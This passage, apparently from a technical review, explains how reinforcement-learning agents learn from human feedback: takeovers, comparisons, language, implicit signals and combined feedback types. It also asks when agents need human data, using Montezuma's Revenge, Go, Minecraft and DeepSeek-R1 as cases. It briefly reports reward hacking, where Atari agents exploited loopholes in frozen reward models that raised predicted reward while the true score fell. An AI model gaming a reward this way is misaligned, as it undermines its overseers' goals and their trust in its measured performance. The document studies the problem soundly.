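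The timing and length of takeovers also matter. The supervisor intervened often at first and less as the robot improved, until the recorded intervention rate reached zero. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly finishing the task for the robot, because early in training this makes the program overestimate the value of situations from which only the person could succeed. Short corrections worked better, with the robot free to explore between them. In September 2026, *ReF-HIL* (2026) still used this approach as a baseline for a new method on five real manipulation tasks.

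In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to a large model that turns camera images and a written command into robot movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence had already trained the model on demonstrations from many robots. In their method, RECAP, the robot attempts a task, a person labels the attempt a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain before success. If it predicts 100 steps before a 10-step movement, 90 should remain afterwards. If it then predicts 80, the movement has gained 10 steps and has a positive advantage. If it predicts 110, the movement has lost 20 steps and has a negative advantage.

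The program turns this number into a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", using a threshold for each task. The robot model trains on both good and bad movements with their labels, and in use it receives the positive label. The program always labels human corrections positive, regardless of the number. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP for humanoid robots in shops, keeps this rule. The rule is reasonable if the operator always corrects the robot well, but it also turns an operator's mistakes into examples of good behaviour.

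The researchers collected 600 unaided attempts at assembling cardboard boxes and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds. The robot's hourly output doubled, and it folded and labelled boxes successfully about 90% of the time. On espresso-making and the harder laundry task, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

These gains don't measure the effect of takeovers alone. In an easier laundry test, the robot learned from 300 unaided attempts in each of two rounds and still completed 50% more items per hour. In another, which required a shirt's collar to face up, it reached 97% success without corrections. Amin and colleagues explain that takeovers interrupt the robot, vary in quality and do little for subtle matters such as speed. The researchers used takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it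 wouldn't find by itself. Takeovers were only part of the human work, because people also had to judge the attempts and reset the equipment.

### Turning words into training signals

A person can say in one sentence what would take many physical corrections to convey. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm needs numbers or examples, and how to convert the sentence into them depends on what the sentence is about.

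An *instruction* specifies what to do, such as "Take the mug to the table." The program can train a reward model to score how much progress the robot makes towards that result in a video. A *description* specifies what matters, such as "Keep the rug dry, even if it takes longer." The program can then give more weight to keeping the rug dry and less to time, or set a limit that the robot must observe. A *critique* is about the robot's earlier attempt, for example "You went too close to the rug." The program can lower the reward for that part of the trajectory, or look for a similar trajectory further from the rug and store it as the preferred one in a comparison. Developers can also ask a chatbot to revise its answer in response to a critique, then train it on the revision.

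Bıyık describes ReWiND, a 2025 method that learns from instructions. Its reward model starts with a few demonstration videos for each of several tasks and learns to predict progress from the video and the instruction. In a successful six-frame video, progress rises from 1/6 to 6/6. Successful demonstrations contain no failures, so the program creates examples of failure by playing part of a video backwards. The robot then appears, for example, to reach for a cup and move away, and the target progress goes 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6. The program also pairs videos with the wrong instructions and sets their target progress to zero.

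A policy then trains on the original recordings with these scores as rewards. For a new task, a person supplies only the instruction, and the robot practises while the reward model scores its attempts. The ReWiND paper reports that the method did about twice as well as competing methods in simulation and improved the existing policy of a real two-armed robot fivefold. The person contributes little, but the result depends on whether the reward model interprets the new instruction correctly.

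Critiques can save time as well. In another method from Bıyık's group, people watched one trajectory and said how it should change, and a program translated between sentences and differences in movement. Learning took almost half as much time as with pairwise comparisons, partly because people watched one trajectory instead of two. What people choose to comment on also helps. Someone who mentions the size of the slices, and not the amount of syrup, reveals which of the two matters more to them at that moment. Short comments often give a direction without an amount. If someone says "larger slices", the program still has to work out how large.

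### Reading a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted, as Jeon and colleagues do. Its method interprets the function in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so the reward favours short routes and discourages walking on grass. The robot later comes to lava, which Alice never considered and the reward does not penalise. If the robot takes the reward literally, it may walk straight into the lava.

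*Inverse reward design* asks which true rewards would have made Alice's version a sensible thing to write. If her reward leads to good behaviour on dirt and grass, it is good evidence about those surfaces. But none of her test maps contained lava, so she would have had no reason to write anything different whether she feared lava or liked it. The method expresses this as

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ) / Z(w)

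where w holds the weights of a possible true reward, P(w) is its probability before the robot sees Alice's reward, and φ lists the average features of the behaviour that her reward produces on the maps she had in mind. Z(w) adds up the corresponding exponential for every reward she could have written. The *rationality parameter* β says how reliably Alice is assumed to choose a good reward. At zero, her reward tells the robot nothing. On a map without lava, the lava feature is zero whatever she writes, so the weight on lava has no effect on the evidence. The robot ends up as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

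The robot then has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 per square, and each move subtracts 1 from the reward. A direct route takes four moves, two of them over lava, and a detour takes six moves and avoids lava. Lava is worth 0 on average, so the direct route has an expected reward of −4 and the detour −6. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. The direct route could give −24, so the robot takes the detour. It would also go around gold if its designer had never mentioned gold. The researchers suggest that robots should eventually ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead of always avoiding them.

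The experiments used simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it could recognise it as a separate type of terrain, and usually avoided it even when it saw only 50 raw sensor readings and had no category for lava. The method did worse when a classifier first assigned every square to one of the known types, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. No people wrote rewards for these experiments, and the model of Alice's errors was simple. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the right one.

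*Inverse Reward Design* addresses reward hacking in the same way. Two sensors gave matching readings for the target during training, but one of them later registered lava as the target. Alice's reward gave the robot no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it headed for a target that both detected. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several written rewards. A designer can write one reward for driving on dry roads and another for wet roads, instead of making a single formula work everywhere. The program combines the rewards, treating each as evidence about the same underlying goal. This reduced the work for designers and improved the resulting behaviour.

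### Signals people don't mean to send

Alice meant to tell the robot something, whereas people give implicit feedback without intending to. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort, but people may not know that anyone is using it.

*Gaze* shows what a person is attending to. The surveys by Zhang and colleagues describe experiments that tracked people's eyes as they played Atari games. A network learned to predict where the players looked, and agents that used its predictions imitated the players better. This works because players mostly look at the game. At home, an owner may be looking at the television, and a long look at the rug could mean either worry or admiration, so gaze is a poor guide to whether the agent's behaviour is good. An eye tracker in a home would also record what people read and whom they watch, so agreeing to robot training shouldn't count as agreeing to every use of the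 recording.

*Facial expressions* can convey approval more directly. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people watching an agent perform a task badly, then trained a network to link their facial reactions to events in the task. The network could infer which events had higher rewards, and live reactions helped to improve the agent's policy. The network could also be used to judge a robot's movements. But these viewers had a task to watch and knew what counted as success, whereas someone at home may smile at a message on their phone or stay expressionless through a serious mistake. A camera in the home also films guests who haven't agreed to train the robot.

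*Brain signals* include a brief electrical response that occurs when a person notices an error. Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017, *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*) detected this response with scalp electrodes while people watched a robot choose between two objects. The robot could use the signal to correct its choice, but the experiment didn't use it to train a new policy. The response is difficult to detect in a single trial, and even a fairly accurate detector can mislead when mistakes are rare. If the robot errs once in ten actions, and the detector catches 80% of mistakes but raises a false alarm on 20% of correct actions, only 31% of its alarms indicate a real mistake. Secret recording is unlikely because people have to put on electrodes, but once wearing them, they can't easily withhold a reaction, and the recordings may contain information about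 their health.

A robot can learn people's preferences from the state of a room before it has seen anyone act. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. Suppose a careless walker would knock it over on 5% of crossings. After 60 careless crossings, the vase would have less than a 5% chance of still standing. Finding it intact is therefore strong evidence that people took care if they have crossed the room 60 times, but almost none if they have crossed it once. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm and tested it in small simulated environments. The algorithm inferred which side effects to avoid and how people wanted things arranged.

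Real rooms are harder to interpret. A pile of clothes on the floor may be where its owner wants it, or the owner may not have had time to move it. The robot also needs a model of how the room could have reached its present state and a rough idea of how long people have lived there. It can infer people's habits from the room without watching them on camera, including the habits of people who share the home but never agreed to the robot's presence. If one person in the home always tidies up after the others, the robot may mistake that person's preferences for everyone's.

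## Which kind of feedback tells an agent most, and can the kinds be combined?

Over a week, the household robot's owner might steer it round the rug, choose between two recorded crossings and press the stop button. All three are evidence about the same reward function, but to combine them, a program needs a common way to work out how strongly each one favours one reward function over another. Such a method exists for most kinds of feedback, and it shows that the most informative kind depends on how much the agent already knows and how reliable the teacher is.

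### Every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat feedback as a *reward-rational choice*. The person picks one option from a set and is more likely to pick an option that leads to more reward. To apply this idea, a designer has to specify which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option stands for. If the person picks option c, and ψ(c) is the trajectory it stands for, then

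P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where r gives the total reward of a trajectory and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. As in inverse reward design, a higher rationality parameter β means a more reliable choice. With two trajectories and β at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that people settle for a good enough option. When the only information about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best option on average, this formula adds the fewest assumptions.

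| Feedback | Options the owner had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two crossings on the screen | Those two crossings |
| Demonstration | Every crossing the owner could have steered | The crossing itself |
| Stop | Press the button, or do nothing | Pressing: the crossing so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the whole planned crossing |
| Praise or blame | "Good" or "bad" | "Good": the crossing the robot made. "Bad": the crossing the owner expected |
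| Sentence | The sentences the owner might have said | Any crossing that fits the sentence |

A stop is therefore a comparison between standing still and carrying on.

A comparison is the only kind of feedback where the program has access to the options the person chose from. For the other kinds, the designer has to guess what else the person might have done. This guess can help the program interpret language. Taken literally, "keep off the rug" also fits a robot that never moves, but an owner who wanted that would probably have said "stay there". A program that considers what else the owner could have said will treat standing still as an unlikely meaning.

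### How much the robot can learn from one crossing

Suppose the robot knows that each step carries a penalty of 1, and thinks crossing the rug is equally likely to carry a penalty of 2 or none. The path across the rug is one step shorter, and the robot sees its owner take the longer path.

If the rug costs 2, the longer path is better by 1. With β at 1, the owner takes it with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. If the rug costs nothing, the longer path is worse by 1, and the owner takes it 27% of the time. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the even starting odds:

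(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 73%

The robot's belief that the rug matters rises from 50% to 73%. With β at 3, the two probabilities are 95% and 5%, and the same crossing raises the belief to 95%.

If the owner's true β is 1 but the program assumes 3, the robot will be 95% sure after such a crossing but right only 73% of the time, so it may act on a mistake. The opposite error does less harm. If the true β is 3 and the program assumes 1, the robot will be less sure than it could be and will need more feedback, but three crossings by the longer path will bring it to 95%.

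The robot can also draw the wrong conclusion if it is mistaken about which options the owner had. If a chair was blocking the short path, the owner had to take the other path, regardless of how they felt about the rug. The robot's belief should then stay at 50%, but if it overlooks the chair, it will raise that belief to 73% or more.

### Estimating how reliable the teacher is

Many programs leave β at 1 or use one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that this is a mistake, because choosing between two finished crossings is often easier than steering a good one. They estimate β separately for each kind. Before the real teaching starts, they give the person a known reward and ask for feedback as if that reward were the person's own goal. The program then finds the β that makes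 those answers most probable.

In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, teachers gave demonstrations, comparisons or stops to an agent moving across coloured grids. The program estimated β from five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then used five more to infer an unknown reward from 1,000 candidates. When teachers were very unreliable, the estimated β worked much better than the default of 1, and about as well as the true value. The estimate also helped when teachers had systematic biases instead of random errors, and the researchers report a benefit with real people too.

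They recommend guessing a low β when a good estimate isn't available. If the teacher never errs, the true reward remains among those that best fit the teacher's choices, whatever β the program assumes. But if the teacher makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the rug example, suppose the rug carries no penalty and the owner takes the longer path by mistake. The probability the robot gives the true reward falls to 27% if it assumes a β of 1, 5% if it assumes 3 and 0.2% if it assumes 6.

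### Adding up different kinds

Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying the probabilities of the choices, each with its own β. Suppose the owner steers the longer path, with a β of 1, and later picks the longer crossing in a comparison, with a β of 3. The program's belief that the rug matters rises to 98%. If the owner picks the shorter crossing instead, the belief falls to 12%, because the comparison's higher β gives it more weight than the demonstration. Once the program has good estimates of β, nobody has to decide separately how much weight to give each kind of feedback.

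The multiplication assumes that the person's errors are independent. If the owner picks the longer crossing only because they steered that way a minute earlier, the program counts the same mistake twice.

Jeon and colleagues use a robot arm to illustrate the benefit of combining kinds of feedback. The arm has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 candidate rewards. A designer's written reward produced the right movement in two training settings, but many candidates consistent with it still took the arm too close to the person or table in two new settings. A corrected movement and then a comparison eliminated those candidates, and every remaining reward produced the right movement in all four settings.

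The person's choice of which kind of feedback to give can also tell the agent something. An owner who presses the stop button when a light push was possible probably thought a push would not be enough. Jeon and colleagues model this as another choice, called a *meta-choice*.

### Choosing what to ask for

A program can also decide which kind of feedback to request. For each possible question, it works out how likely each answer is and how that answer would change its beliefs. It then asks the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the one that should reduce its uncertainty most on average.

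In the rug example, the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty, as much as in a coin toss. The owner's choice between the two paths removes 0.16 bits on average if β is 1, and 0.72 bits if β is 3. The more reliable choice therefore provides about 4.5 times as much information, and it provides more per minute if the owner takes less than 4.5 times as long to make it.

Jeon and colleagues tried a related selection rule on eight simulated grids, with a teacher who never made mistakes. The program did best by asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later. Using both kinds left less error than demonstrations alone and required fewer questions than comparisons alone.

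Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) help to explain this order in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They measured how many possible rewards remained after a perfect teacher gave feedback on a small grid. With five pieces of each kind, demonstrations left the fewest and stops left the most. A demonstration implies that each action was at least as good as every alternative, whereas a comparison only ranks two trajectories. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest possible rewards, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Comparisons can also rank two bad crossings, while demonstrations only show that the best behaviour is better than the rest.

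Some uncertainty remains however much feedback people give in one environment, as with the size of the rug penalty. Larian and colleagues propose a method that first selects environments in which different features of the reward affect the best behaviour, then selects inexpensive feedback within them. The rewards it learned worked better in new environments than those learned from the same amount of feedback spread evenly.

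It is sometimes better to start with comparisons than with demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative when teachers were very unreliable, even if β was the same for both kinds of feedback. This is probably because a program can choose two very different trajectories to compare, which makes the better one easier to recognise, while a poor demonstrator can make a mistake at every step. A program that overestimates how reliable the demonstrator is may keep asking for demonstrations when it should switch to comparisons.

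### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations with comparisons in nine games. An expert game tester recorded a few playthroughs of each game, and the agent first learned to imitate them. It then trained on rewards from a model fitted to comparisons between clips of its own play. In most runs, a program made up to 6,800 of these comparisons per game, using the game score, which was hidden from the agent.

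Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They can be quick to record. The four Beam Rider recordings last about 45 minutes in total, while 3,400 comparisons would take about three to five hours at the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues. Even a fifth of the recordings, usually a single game, improved results significantly.

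The benefit of adding demonstrations to comparisons depended on the game. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. An agent that makes no progress produces similar clips, so the teacher can convey little by comparing them. In Q*bert, demonstrations with 1,100 comparisons worked better than 6,800 comparisons alone. In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse, probably because the expert played rather badly.

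With about 1,000 comparisons, agents also beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and with more comparisons they played better than people in Pong and Enduro. In Private Eye, however, training on comparisons badly damaged the policy learned by imitation. Ibarz and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing clips of the expert's recorded play with clips of the agent's early play and automatically marking the expert's as better. These extra comparisons also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but they hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert hadn't used the effective tactic of sending the ball behind the wall.

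As in the 2017 experiment, the comparisons had to continue during training. When the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were much worse. The agents had found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while lowering the game score.

### Experiments with more than two kinds

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared its six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving tasks. For each kind, a program generated 10,000 pieces of feedback using the true reward and expert agents. Descriptions and preferences between descriptions usually did best, but demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. Other kinds often matched or beat comparisons between trajectories, the usual kind. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, descriptions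 remained more accurate than ratings or comparisons.

The program produced the descriptions by dividing situations and actions into 10,000 groups and stating the average true reward of each. A household robot's owner can say that wet rugs are bad, but can't assign accurate numbers to thousands of situations. The results therefore show that such detailed information is useful, but not that people's descriptions would work better than their comparisons.

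The experiment also showed that the kind of feedback that best reveals the reward may not train the best agent. On a simulated humanoid, a reward model learned from demonstrations agreed poorly with the true reward, but the agent still performed almost as well as an expert. On a four-legged robot, reward models agreed closely with the true reward, but the agents performed badly.

Averaging the reward models from the six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. The average matched the best single kind on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d, another simulated two-legged robot, it did no better than a typical single kind. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL* that separately trained models can put rewards on different scales. If one model scores a clean crossing 1 point above a dirty one, and another scores the dirty one 100 points above the clean one, the second will dominate the average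 even if it is less reliable.

One method trains a single network on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. The network predicts the reward in each situation and how uncertain that prediction is. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for how likely the teacher's response was under the predicted rewards. For ratings, the program learns the boundaries between grades, so the gap between a 3 and a 4 can differ from the gap between a 2 and a 3. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make all the feedback probable, while keeping them close to their starting assumptions unless there is good evidence to move them.

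The results still depend on those formulas. The same press of a stop button can support different conclusions about the reward, because papers model stops differently. Jeon and colleagues model the person as choosing between stopping the robot and letting it continue. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person sees the whole plan and chooses the best moment to stop. In *MAVRL*, the chance of a stop grows as the agent makes mistakes, and recent mistakes count more.

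Baur and colleagues tested the method on three grids and three simulated control tasks. On their scale, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and random behaviour scores 0. Using all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best result on four of the six tasks. On a grid with a cliff, joint training scored 100, while averaging separate reward models scored 54.9. Among the single kinds, demonstrations did best where rewards were rare. One demonstration scored 95.0 on a sparse grid, and 32 scored 115.7 on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. Ratings did best at balancing a pole, scoring 100.

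Demonstrations also caused the largest losses when they were unreliable. In one test, the program used a value for the demonstrator's β that was 100 times the true one. The combined model then kept only 38% to 50% of its usual score on two of the grids, even though the other three kinds of feedback were sound. When the researchers instead corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stops, it kept at least 90%. Corrupting all four kinds lowered the score about as much as corrupting the demonstrations alone. The program probably treated every step of a bad demonstration as strong evidence, much like the robot that reached 95% confidence after one crossing.

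In the main experiments, the combined model received more feedback than the models trained on one kind. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test that gave every model the same amount, 256 pieces of feedback for Lunar Lander and 64 for the other tasks. Combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the three control tasks, but on the grids, using only one informative kind often worked better than dividing the total among several.

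### What changes with real teachers

A simulated teacher spends no time or effort on an answer, so these experiments mostly count pieces of feedback, not the time a person would need to give it. But landing a spacecraft well 32 times is much harder for a person than giving 32 ratings. An expert program can also demonstrate tasks that few people could perform. Most of the simulated errors were random, but real people may repeat the same mistake, and more feedback won't average that out.

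Ibarz and colleagues tested part of this difference by hiring contractors to make the comparisons in place of the program. The contractors' choices led to similar results in most games, better results only in Beam Rider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors had tried to encourage progress by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, but the resulting reward led the agent to repeat fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalised deaths, which the game score does not. These results show how people differ from a program when making comparisons, but not whether people are better at comparisons or demonstrations.

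*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes two small studies with real teachers. In one, 20 people taught a robot through several kinds of input in a simulated kitchen and a sorting task. Their feedback improved its performance, but some kinds of input were not intuitive, and people became frustrated when the robot ignored their input. The other study, with 27 participants, found that selecting questions by expected information gain worked well.

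The same paper lists other things that affect the quality of feedback, including the task, the stage of training, the teacher's knowledge and personality, and the mental effort involved. An estimate of β from a short session may therefore be wrong by the end of a long one. *RLHF-Blender* is a tool for studying these effects. Its interface lets people give several kinds of feedback on the same behaviour.

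### A guide to choosing

The table brings together the experiments on each kind of feedback. Its estimates of human effort are rough, because few of the experiments measured how long people took.

| Kind | Useful when | Cost of an answer | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The teacher performs the task well and the agent rarely finds reward by itself | High, but a few may be enough | Slips and bad habits, which the agent may copy or mistake for goals |
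| Comparisons | The teacher can judge the task and the agent's attempts differ enough to compare | A few seconds for short clips, but the agent may need thousands | Wrong choices between similar clips; favouring apparent progress |
| Ratings | The teacher can judge a single attempt and use a scale consistently | Low | Different people use the scale differently, and standards can shift |
| Corrections and takeovers | The teacher can repair a particular mistake | High, because someone has to watch | Imprecise pushes; poor control during a takeover |
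| Stops | The agent might cause damage | One press, but someone has to watch | Needless or late stops; no information about what to do instead |
| Words | The teacher can say what matters | One sentence | The program may misunderstand, and the sentence may not say how much to change |

If the teacher is skilled and the agent is a beginner, it is sensible to start with a few demonstrations and then use comparisons. Comparisons or ratings are safer if the teacher can recognise good behaviour but not produce it, especially since other kinds of feedback may not make up for bad demonstrations. A short test with a known goal can show how reliable the teacher is with each kind of feedback. If the result is unclear, the program should assume a lower β, which treats the teacher as less reliable.

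A second kind of feedback is worth adding when it provides information that the first cannot. The household robot's owner could steer it through one room many times without showing whether they dislike wet rugs or just prefer routes beside the wall. Asking them to compare a route away from the wall that leaves the rug dry with a route beside the wall that leaves it wet would test this directly.

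## When does an agent need people to reach human-level performance?

Suppose the household robot has to open a latched cupboard, and a sensor gives it a reward of 1 when the door opens. The reward already defines the goal, so a person can only help the robot learn faster. That help might save a few minutes, or it might save more time than the robot's entire working life. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) call such difficulties problems of *aptitude*, which concern whether and how fast an agent can learn, and distinguish them from problems of *alignment*, which concern whether it learns to behave as people intend.

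### The search for a first success

Suppose opening the cupboard takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four options for each, and the robot gets no reward until the door opens. Only one of the 4²⁰ possible sequences works, so random search needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. A simulator that tried a million sequences a second would take about 13 days, but a real robot that made one attempt a minute would take about two million years.

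Suppose the owner guides the robot through the task once and a program records it. The program places the robot one move from the end, where random guessing finds the right move in four tries on average. The robot learns that move, starts one move earlier, needs about four more tries, and so on. It makes about 80 attempts in total, or 840 moves if every attempt runs to the end. A task of 40 moves has about 10²⁴ possible sequences, but the robot would need only 3,280 moves of practice.

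Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, describe this as the difference between exponential and quadratic growth. They confirmed it in a toy task where an agent walks along a cliff and falls off at the first wrong step. Practical algorithms need many more repetitions than the calculation suggests, because a neural network rarely learns what to do from a single success.

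More frequent rewards and earlier training can also shorten the search. If the sensor also rewarded the robot after every fifth correct move, the robot would need four searches of 1,024 sequences each, or about 4,100 attempts in total. Earlier training can help even more. A robot that already chose the right move half the time would open the door about once in a million attempts, and one that chose it 90% of the time would succeed in about one attempt in eight.

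### Montezuma's Revenge with and without a demonstration

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and a rope, jump over a skull and climb another ladder to reach the first key. Random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded a single demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The demonstration lasted about 15 minutes and scored 71,500 points.

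Their agent started each attempt from a point in the recording, at first near the end. Once at least 20% of attempts scored as well from that point as the demonstration had, the program moved the starting point earlier. The agent trained on the game score, so it could depart from the recorded moves. It eventually scored 74,500, partly by collecting more diamonds and using a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about.

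This took 50 billion frames of play and two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and the resulting policy was fragile. When the researchers made the agent repeat its previous action at random a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. The method also worked much worse in two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) presents Go-Explore, a program that needs no demonstration. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping screens that look alike at low resolution. It picks a situation, restores the game to that point, takes random actions and saves anything new. In the cupboard example, if every wrong move ended the attempt at once, a program that could return to its furthest point would need about four tries per move, or about 80 attempts in total, the same as with a demonstration.

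Go-Explore then uses its best trajectories for backward practice. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, says this differs from learning with human demonstrations only in that the algorithm produces the demonstrations itself. The final agent averaged 43,791 points with random repeats, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. This result shows that an agent can get past the first key without a person. Its advantage over Salimans and Chen's 10,000 doesn't prove that automatic demonstrations are better, because Go-Explore trained with the repeats and drew on ten runs of exploration instead of one recording.

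People still supplied the score and a simulator that could save and restore the game. In another version, they also told the program the level and the character's room, position and keys. The average score then rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. So whether an agent has reached "human level" in this game depends a great deal on which human we compare it with.

### Go and StarCraft

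When a program plays Go against a copy of itself, one side always wins, so there is always a success to learn from. Even so, DeepMind's early AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through self-play. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started by playing random moves. Its neural network predicts good moves and the likely winner, and a search uses these predictions to examine possible continuations. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the actual winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

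After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. This result is weak evidence about the value of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added roughly 600 Elo points. A player rated 1,200 points higher should win 99.9% of games.

A network of the same design, trained to predict moves from human games, started out stronger than AlphaGo Zero and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. That network had only imitated people. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89–11. Since AlphaGo Master also used hand-written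 features of the board, this match doesn't isolate the effect of human games either. But the experiments do establish that an agent can reach superhuman performance at Go without human games.

AlphaGo Zero's designers still gave it the complete rules of Go, so it could simulate any continuation and score any finished game. They also matched the network to the board's grid and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

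Self-play alone worked less well in StarCraft II, where players command many units in real time and can't see the whole map. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the game's Grandmaster league in 2019, first learned to imitate a large collection of human games. A penalty during later training discouraged it from drifting too far from human play. Versions trained without human games were much weaker. Two beginners can keep beating each other without discovering the strategies that strong players use, even though nearly every game gives them a win or loss to learn from.

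### Minecraft from videos and from scratch

Go and StarCraft are unusual because large collections of their games record every move. For most activities on a computer, the only plentiful record is video, which doesn't show what keys a person pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, tried to learn from such videos of Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft them into tools.

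Their agent took 20 mouse and keyboard actions a second. At that speed, chopping a log from a tree directly in front of the player takes 60 attack actions in a row. A random agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

The researchers gathered about 70,000 hours of suitable video. They also paid contractors to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers actions from video. This model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one, because the model can also use later frames. Behavioural cloning could then use all the videos, with the inferred actions as labels.

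The cloned agent was well below human level. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. But it could chop down trees, which gave reinforcement learning something to improve. After reinforcement learning, the agent could make diamond tools, a result that Baker and colleagues were the first to report. Making these tools takes proficient players more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

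A year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) described DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, with no human recordings. It learns a *world model*, which predicts how the game will respond to the agent's actions, and practises inside that model. The same settings worked across more than 150 tasks.

But DreamerV3 had an easier task than the video-trained agent. It could craft an item with a single command instead of dragging materials around a menu, and it only had to find a diamond, not make a tool from several. Its designers had also used their knowledge of the game to reward it for each of twelve items on the way, which broke one very long search into shorter ones.

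Its successor, Dreamer 4, went back to using recordings of people playing. It learned a world model from them and practiced only inside that model. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it obtained diamonds without taking any action in the real game during training, and used 100 times less data than the VPT agent. The recordings let it avoid the trial and error in the real game that DreamerV3 had used in place of human recordings. Avoiding trial and error matters little in Minecraft, where mistakes do no harm, but it could matter a great deal for robots.

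### Training on answers that a program can check

For a language model, the closest thing to a game score is a verifiable reward. A program can check the model's final answer to a maths problem against the known solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the simplest version, in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

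The Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards of this kind to train R1-Zero, which had no examples of how to reason through a problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains the method. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the program compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Answers also earned a reward for following the required format, but this example counts only correctness. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

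This is the cupboard problem again. A model with a 0.1% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 wrong 98% of the time, compared with 7% for a model with a 15.6% chance. R1-Zero started at 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. After training on about 5.3 million answers, it scored 77.9%, well above the average human competitor.

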